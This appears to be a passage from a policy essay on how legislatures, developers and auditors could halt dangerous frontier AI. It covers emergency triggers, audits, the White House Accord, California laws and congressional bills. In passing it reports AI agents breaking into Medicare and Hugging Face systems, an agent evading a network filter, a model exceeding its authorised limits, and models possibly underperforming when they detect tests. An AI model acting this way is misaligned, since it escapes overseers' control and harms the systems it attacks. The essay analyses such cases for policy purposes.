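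Stock exchanges have used advance triggers for decades, and their failures are instructive. After the crash of 1987, American exchanges adopted "circuit breakers", which halt all trading if prices fall by a set percentage. In May 2010, share prices fell by about 9% and largely recovered within minutes, but the circuit breakers did not trigger because the first threshold was 10%. Regulators later lowered it to 7%. China introduced its own circuit breakers in January 2016, with a halt at 5% and an early close at 7%. Investors who feared being trapped apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators withdrew the system.

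An AI trigger could fail in the same ways. A developer whose model was close to a threshold might rush to release it, or train it to score just below the threshold. Models that can detect when they are being tested might also score below it without anyone intending this. Governments can manipulate triggers too if the law lets the president alone decide what counts as an emergency, as the border emergency suggests. A trigger is safer when it depends on a result that somebody outside the executive can check.

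Officials may also miss the triggering event. In the Medicare case, a legal trigger of "an AI agent breaks into a government system" would have had no effect for weeks, because nobody who could activate it knew about the breach. Triggers therefore need to be backed by a duty to report such events, and some should be easy to observe, such as a serious incident or a developer's own warning.

A test that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose developers release seven models a month, or 84 a year, and two of them are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag about two dangerous models and four harmless ones (2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and 82 × 0.05 = 4.1), so roughly seven alarms in ten would be false. A trigger should therefore start a short delay and a closer examination, not a ban.

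The hardest case is a danger that nobody listed. A legislature can still limit how long a power lasts without knowing what officials will use it for, as the British Act does by combining a broad definition of an emergency with a seven-day limit. Schmitt's claim that "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated", quoted by Criddle (2010) in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, therefore doesn't support his conclusion that the ruler must have unlimited discretion. An AI law could allow 14 days for dangers that it defines precisely, and only three or four for an unlisted one. It could also make the precise definitions expire after a year or so, since a test that identifies dangerous models today may soon cover nearly all models or miss all the dangerous ones.

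### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Officials can find some of the gaps in such a law by rehearsing an emergency. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from government agencies and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, spent four hours discussing how they would respond to an attack involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise that September in San Francisco.

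CISA used both exercises to write a voluntary "playbook", published in January 2025, on what companies and officials should tell each other and when. Following it could have got OpenAI's warning to the right person in Australia more quickly, but it gives CISA no power to delay a model or make a company hand over information. The exercises therefore rehearsed communication between willing participants and were a poor guide to what would happen if a developer refused.

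RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, tested harder decisions in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", described in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Players took the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, cyberattacks had hit American infrastructure, and AI agents seemed to be involved. The players had to recommend a response before they knew whether a hostile state, a criminal group or the agents themselves were behind the attacks. Retaliating against a foreign government would be disastrous if no government was responsible, while negotiating with one would not stop agents acting on their own. To find out who was responsible, the players needed technical evidence that the government might not have had the staff or access to collect.

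Exercises like these are weak evidence of what real officials would do. The designers choose the scenario, the players risk nothing, and a few sessions cannot show how often a plan would fail. The exercises are better at revealing missing phone numbers, gaps in legal powers and disagreements about who is in charge. An exercise built on the Monday case could include a judge, the leaders of both parties in Congress and a developer instructed to resist. After the first simulated week, the officials would have to ask the legislators for a renewal, using only the evidence they could legally show them.

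## Leaving decisions with developers and outside auditors

A developer can hold back its own model without emergency powers. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped a release it had planned for October without needing approval from a court or Congress. Developers know their models best and can act within hours, but they collect the revenue from a release and bear only part of any harm it causes. A public agency answers to the people who would suffer that harm, though it may know less about the model and move slowly. Some legislators and researchers hope outside auditors can provide what developers and agencies each lack, because auditors could examine a company's confidential information without having a stake in the release.

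### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a safe model is worth 10 to society. A dangerous model brings the same benefit but causes harm of 100, so its net value is −90. 8% of new models are dangerous, and the developer knows which ones. The developer keeps the whole benefit and bears a share s of any harm, so it gains from releasing a dangerous model if s is below 10%.

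Such a developer releases everything, and the average model is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90, or 2. If its share rises above a tenth, it withholds only the dangerous models, and the average rises to 0.92 × 10, or 9.2.

Suppose an agency decides, and it catches a fraction c of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks a fraction f of the safe ones. The average value is then 2 + 7.2c − 9.2f.

| Who decides | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Average value |
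|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Informed developer bearing under a tenth of the harm | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Agency with competent testers | 70% | 20% | 5.2 |
| Informed developer bearing over a tenth of the harm | 100% | 0% | 9.2 |

An agency that guesses which models are dangerous does worse than no agency, because it blocks so many safe ones. A legislature could therefore do harm by granting the power to block models before it has funded testers. But an agency that wrongly blocks 20% of safe models only has to catch about 26% of the dangerous ones to improve on a developer that releases everything.

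The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. The agency with competent testers does better than releasing everything only if more than about 3% of models are dangerous. At 2%, releasing everything is worth 8 on average, while the agency's decisions are worth 7.3. Two people who agree about an agency's competence could therefore still disagree about whether it should have the power to block a release.

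The last row gives the best argument for liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. The law professor Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand the risk better than officials do. It loses that advantage when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

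All three conditions may hold for frontier models. In the example, a developer with assets of 8 can pay for only 8% of the harm before it goes bankrupt, and it releases the dangerous model regardless of the law. Victims of an attack on a power grid would also have to prove which model had helped the attackers. Compulsory insurance could provide more money for victims, but insurers have very little experience to help them price it.

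The example also depends on the developer knowing which models are dangerous. If it cannot tell, earns only 3 of the 10 because customers get the rest, and must pay for all the harm, its expected bill of 8 per model exceeds its revenue. It then releases nothing, and society loses an average of 2 per model. Strict liability could therefore make a developer too cautious.

Even a company that knows a good deal about its product and pays heavily for its mistakes can misjudge a release. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. The people who approve a release may never learn what some employees know, and they may underestimate what a disaster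 would cost the company.

The example also leaves out developers' options to add safeguards or release a model to a few customers first. It doesn't account for competitors, and holding a model back prevents less harm if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous one. It omits models that a company uses only internally, like the one in the Medicare breach.

### What developers did in 2026

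OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 although no law required it to. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Eight days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model planned for release in October,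 had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

These decisions were expensive, and they count against the view that developers always put revenue first. In the terms of the example, OpenAI already bore some of the harm through its reputation, possible lawsuits and the threat of regulation. But it did not pause until its agents had attacked another company, and the September agent got past the filter 23 days after the largest run resumed. OpenAI alone also decided when its safeguards were good enough to start again.

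METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 developers. Eight of the policies, including Anthropic's, set conditions under which the company would halt development. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

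There is a reasonable case for the change. If competitors are only weeks behind, a pause by one company delays the danger by only weeks and may leave the lead to a less careful developer. But every developer in a close race could reason the same way, so the pledge would lapse when the public most needed it. All 12 policies METR examined also explained how the company could revise them.

Companies' conduct has not closely followed their pledges. In August, six months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A company that has dropped a pledge may still stop, but outsiders have less to hold it to if it decides to carry on.

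### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

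The accord leaves the companies a great deal of freedom. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or hold back a model. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

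A company's internal auditors will probably see the most information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can give its own auditors access to technical secrets with less risk of a leak. But people may doubt their independence because they work for the company they are checking. Having them report to the board instead of to managers reduces this problem, provided the directors are willing to challenge the chief executive.

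On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others and to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The announcement, like an executive order, could not give the force new powers over companies.

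The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
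| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the promises easier to check, at least on whether an auditor exists. But the auditors start a month before the companies must have any minimum standards, so at first they will have little to measure the companies against. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work.

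A company that misses these deadlines breaks no law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that advertised an audit that never took place might face a case. Ferguson would then have to decide whether to pursue a company whose cooperation he was seeking as a leader of the force.

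State law has more effect. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote its accord promises into that framework, they would become enforceable, though the company could later remove them if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The Illinois law goes further than California's by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring.

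In the accord, the companies also promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. These meetings could address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. But competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute could protect agreements on safety testing from such suits while leaving agreements on prices or customers illegal. It would also give the public some say through Congress, which had no part in the accord.

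### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a stronger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their scheme, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those results. Every developer must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules, but may choose which one.

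The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and they can pay higher salaries than a public agency. The government supervises them and withdraws the licence of any that does not achieve the required results. An elected legislature still decides how much risk is acceptable, which gives the scheme a better claim to legitimacy than the accord.

Private regulators could also compete for customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this, so the government has to be able to tell a good regulator from a bad one. It can do this for car accidents, because there are enough of them to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a careful regulator leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one leaves 5%. The careful one has a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe and the careless one has a 77%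 chance, so the government would learn little about either from a clean record.

The government would instead have to count near misses or examine the private regulators' methods. It would need fewer experts for this than for testing every model itself, but they would have to be just as skilled.

### California's two laws

As first written, California's SB 813 would have created something close to a regulatory market, with a large reward for developers who joined. The attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would be immune from civil suits over harm the model caused (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

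In the numerical example, immunity reduces the developer's share of the harm to zero, so a developer that knew the private certifier had missed a danger would still release the model. If the certifier were as accurate as the competent agency, the average value would be 5.2, compared with 9.2 under liability for an informed developer. The immunity could therefore have removed the more valuable incentive.

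The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

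Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says that the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear but that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit might also help the other side if it found a flaw that the company then ignored. Companies with something to hide may therefore prefer a narrow audit or none.

AB 1405, signed the same day, covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with California law. From January 2029, these auditors must register with the state. The bill's text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids them to audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in its subject at the company within the previous 12 months.

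An auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any serious gaps in the auditor's access. But the law requires the auditor to give this report to the company, not to the public. It also lets an individual auditor take a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, although an earlier draft would have imposed a 12-month wait.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the designation criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry. Newsom also asked experts to advise by 16 November 2026 on whether the law should require outside checks of developers' safety filings, on-site auditors, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order did not mandate a kill switch, although the headline of NDTV Profit's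 *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) said California had done so.

Virginia probably had such a law before SB 813, although the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls SB 813 the first in the nation. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) shows that Virginia's governor approved a bill on independent verification organisations in April, and Legilist's *HB 797* (2026) summarises it as a licensing scheme run by the state's information technology agency.

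Software companies were divided over the California laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that the state was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, which cost a developer nothing unless it chooses an audit. The company also asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements, which would cost it more.

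### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, and that they assess the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would examine how a company uses models internally, how well it protects them from theft and how it makes safety decisions. Unlike a test of a finished model, such an audit might have covered the systems that let OpenAI's agents reach Medicare and Hugging Face.

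Four proposed AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 represents the best current practice. Auditors examine particular systems over a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims and examine the company as a whole. Level 4 would involve continuous checks strong enough to rule out serious deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so auditors cannot rule out the kind of cheating Volkswagen did in its emissions tests.

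Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading developers. The levels would make it harder for a company to advertise a brief test as proof that it is safe. Some of the 48 contributors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate models and would gain business if governments adopted the proposal. These contributors also know better than most people what developers withhold.

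Audits go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three. They find that conclusions about a model's behaviour become unreliable fastest, because users find new ways around its safeguards, while conclusions about who may approve a release last much longer. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

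The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about their customers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements.

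Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Factory emissions are also much easier to recheck than the chance that a model will escape control. Still, the experiment shows that how auditors are selected and paid can strongly affect what they report.

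California's laws change auditors' incentives less than the Gujarat experiment did. SB 813 lets a company pay its auditor at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. There are only about five frontier developers, so losing one as a customer could ruin a small auditing firm. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

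Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies now negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. This could be a large improvement, but unless a law requires the access, a company can withdraw it after a critical report.

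A developer that chooses its auditor can also look for a lenient one. Suppose five auditors each catch a dangerous model 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can ask all five and show only the most favourable report, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting a dangerous model cleared. Basing releases on that report would lower the average value in the earlier example from 5.2 to about 3.2. Real auditors use similar tests, so they would share many mistakes and the effect would probably be smaller.

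Two rules would remove most of this advantage. The first would require developers to register every audit before it starts, so that nobody could hide an unfavourable one. Under the second, a state would assign auditors from its approved list and collect their fees itself, much as in Gujarat. California will soon have such a list, but assigning auditors would achieve little there while state laws allow a developer to refuse an audit.

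## Giving decisions to state bodies

A legislature can require AI developers to accept audits. It can also let officials block a release, require a licence, limit how fast a company develops new models, or put the company under public ownership. More control gives officials more chances to prevent harm, but also more power that they could misuse.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had produced three detailed proposals. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, although Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that she had published only a summary of the changes.

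Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the three bills have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish tests for advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep stricter laws. The table compares the bills with proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Power to stop a release | Stricter state laws |
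|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | None | Overridden on frontier safety |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Some overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Kept |
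| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary can block dangerous models | Kept |

### Mandatory tests without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint leaves the release decision with the developer. CAISI would test the most capable models and their safeguards, using expertise and data from the national security agencies, and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. It would have little need to appeal, because CAISI could not block a release.

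Bodies without a veto can still have influence. The US National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes after an accident, not require them, yet it reports that regulators, companies and others have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations. But those recommendations follow crashes that are already widely known. CAISI would be warning a company about harm that had not happened yet, and the company would lose money by acting on the warning.

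OpenAI's blueprint would start the mandatory tests only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. That order makes sense, but the blueprint sets no date, so Congress could postpone the tests indefinitely by underfunding CAISI. A law that both fixed a start date and funded CAISI would prevent this.

The effect of a warning also depends on what happens to a developer that ignores it. OpenAI wants companies to remain accountable for severe harms, but Khan, in a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that its blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves others to devise a workable standard. If courts treated an ignored CAISI warning as strong evidence of negligence, developers would have a good reason to act on such warnings.

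OpenAI has an obvious interest in this design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the company openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. OpenAI's blueprint would now rule out federal approval and override state laws on frontier safety. The argument for building expertise first is good despite OpenAI's interest, but it only justifies delaying a veto until CAISI is competent, and OpenAI does not propose one even then. The company also writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, which is hard to reconcile with letting each lab decide whether to release its own models.

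### Power to block a model

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model's release only in narrow circumstances. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the confidential text, which Politico obtained in October. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then ask a judge to block the release, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

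Under this procedure, a developer could defend itself before it lost any sales. In the Monday case, that protection might put the grid at risk. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report a danger, so if they finished on Wednesday afternoon, they could lawfully report it on Saturday, a day after the release. The developer's lawyers could also argue that the risk was not "imminent" because nobody had yet planned an attack.

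Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill put business interests ahead of safety and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company had a respectable reason for wanting a judge involved, because four months earlier the government had taken two of its models offline without publishing any technical evidence.

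The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would let officials act first. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the secretary would bear the burden of proof at an expedited hearing, and a court could review the decision. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) similarly proposes emergency orders with prompt judicial review. Acting first and reviewing the order afterwards suits an emergency better than Anthropic's sequence, because a wrong order costs the developer a few days of sales, whereas nobody can undo an attack on the grid.

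An appeal is more useful if the law defines what counts as dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might have to argue with the secretary about an undefined level of risk. Under the SAFE AI draft, models must meet government standards, and a judge could ask whether a model met them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also promises due process for developers and civil penalties for violations.

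But the SAFE AI draft would create the power to halt models well before the standards were in place. Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the secretary might have to judge an emergency without the required tests or the evaluators inside companies. The sponsors could reduce this problem by bringing the evaluators in first, since officials can start collecting information before the standards are finished.

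Legislators can also create a strong power that doesn't cover the case they had in mind. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied.

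### Licensing

Under a blocking power, a developer can release its model unless officials intervene, whereas under licensing it has to wait for their approval. If an agency only has enough testers to review two of the seven models that arrive in a month, the other five can be released unreviewed under a blocking power. Under licensing, all five stay off the market, including any harmless ones.

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent organisations would test each model, and the developer would need approval to release it. American courts can generally overturn an agency's refusal if it is arbitrary, but they tend to accept technical judgements that the agency has explained properly. Companies can also sue over unreasonable delay, though a lawsuit could easily outlast the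 few months in which a frontier model earns most of its profit.

A licensing law therefore needs a deadline for the agency's decision and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would release models that nobody had finished testing, but developers shouldn't be refused a licence because the agency lacks staff. A better default might be to let the developer release the model to a limited group of vetted customers while the review continues. The government allowed something similar in June, when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 before it lifted its other controls. Congress would have to publish the criteria for joining the group, or officials could favour their friends.

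Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, because they can more easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people at the big labs sincerely worry about safety, but notes that cheaper rivals threaten the labs' business. Many of these rivals are Chinese open-weight models. Because customers can download and run such models themselves, a developer could hardly meet a licence condition to withdraw one later. Officials may still need that condition for the most dangerous models, but applying it to weaker ones would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic.

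Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed licensing AI companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework in which Congress would decide whether an AI company worth $1 billion or more could operate, and a new federal authority would approve smaller companies. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. High-risk systems would also need approval before release.

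If Congress voted on whether to charter a company, the decision would have a strong democratic mandate. But legislators do not have to give reasons for their votes, and they might refuse a charter because of a company's politics or donations. A judge hearing an appeal would have little to review. Licensing by an agency under published criteria seems safer, because a court can compare the agency's decision with the evidence.

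### Limits on development

Controls on release do not cover models that a developer uses only internally. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called this one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require it of every company. The SAFE AI draft would instead use government evaluators, who would test models before a company deployed them internally or externally.

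Resident evaluators could have noticed the July attack sooner than an agency waiting for a report. An old precedent is the American slaughterhouse, where federal inspectors work on site and companies cannot sell meat across state lines without their approval. The government would need to rotate evaluators to reduce the risk of regulatory capture. Government employees would at least not depend on the developer for their next contract, but they would give the state an unusually close view of the company's secrets.

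In an essay on 30 November, Amodei made considerably stronger proposals than Anthropic's October draft. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he proposed compulsory tests by state agencies or licensed outsiders. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied.

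Amodei also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait might work because it lengthens each development cycle. If a new model takes *g* days to build, and work on it can begin only after a wait of *w* days, the cycle takes *g* + *w* days and progress falls to *g*/(*g* + *w*) of its former speed.

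| Days to build a model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11% slower | 35% slower | 45% slower |
| 30 | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

The wait slows progress more if AI has already shortened the time needed to build a model, which is when a government would most want the delay. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait. Anthropic plans to try the 14-day version and has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 9% on the day of the essay, so investors did not seem to expect the proposals to hurt the company much.

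The SAFE AI draft would give CAISI more flexible powers. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can measure capability. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so CAISI would have to revise those limits often. A developer challenging a limit on capability could reasonably ask which test CAISI had used and whether it measured anything dangerous.

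CAISI would need better information before it could set either kind of limit sensibly. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a separate bill that would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can autonomously research and develop their successors. Congress could pass that bill without agreeing on any limits, and officials would have data if they needed to set limits later.

California may act sooner. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group recommended that the state set safety standards, require independent tests throughout development and order shutdowns in emergencies. The state could also cap the use of AI to build new AI. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that this could mean limiting the computing power a company lets AI systems use for AI research. Inspectors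 would have to distinguish experiments that an AI system runs from those a person directs with its help, and companies would have an incentive to claim that a person was directing the work.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would set a much stricter limit. It would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator exists and permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. The bill's definition, as quoted by WLRN, includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Congress would make the main decision, so a developer's appeal would largely concern whether its system met that definition. There is no agreed test for this, and developers may not know how capable a model will be until they have trained it. A regulator would therefore have to use a rough substitute such as computing power, which would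 also cover some harmless models.

Supporters of a ban have a serious argument that a power to block or withdraw a superintelligent system would come too late if people could not control it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports Amodei's reply that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build such systems first and people would lose great benefits. His company would lose a fortune under a ban, but the point about other countries does not depend on his motives. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The United States could lose its lead if it paused for longer than that, although Chinese developers who learn from American models might slow down too. A ban would be much easier to defend if China and other governments joined it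 and could check each other's compliance.

### Public ownership

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence. He thought that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control such a powerful technology. In his view, elected leaders, with a military chain of command and the courts, had more right to control it. He expected the companies to work with the government much as defence contractors do, without a formal takeover.

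Giving decisions about a technology to state bodies has precedents, including the US government's monopoly over nuclear energy in 1946. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing. The department would also develop options for Congress, including "potential nationalization", but could not take over a company itself. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) overstates this power when it criticises the bill for allowing the department to nationalise the technology.

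Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government will probably gain control of AI companies gradually, without buying them. It could combine security rules, contracts, export controls and influence over company boards. The Trump administration has already used similar tools in other industries. In 2025, it obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which required no large investment but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. It also obtained a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to vote those shares with the company's board on most matters.

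If the government took over a developer outright, the Constitution would require it to pay just compensation, and the owners could contest the amount in court. Officials would then have all the company's information, which would largely solve the problem of getting information from a company they oversee. But the government would also be judging the safety of its own product, and no independent company would be left to appeal its later decisions.

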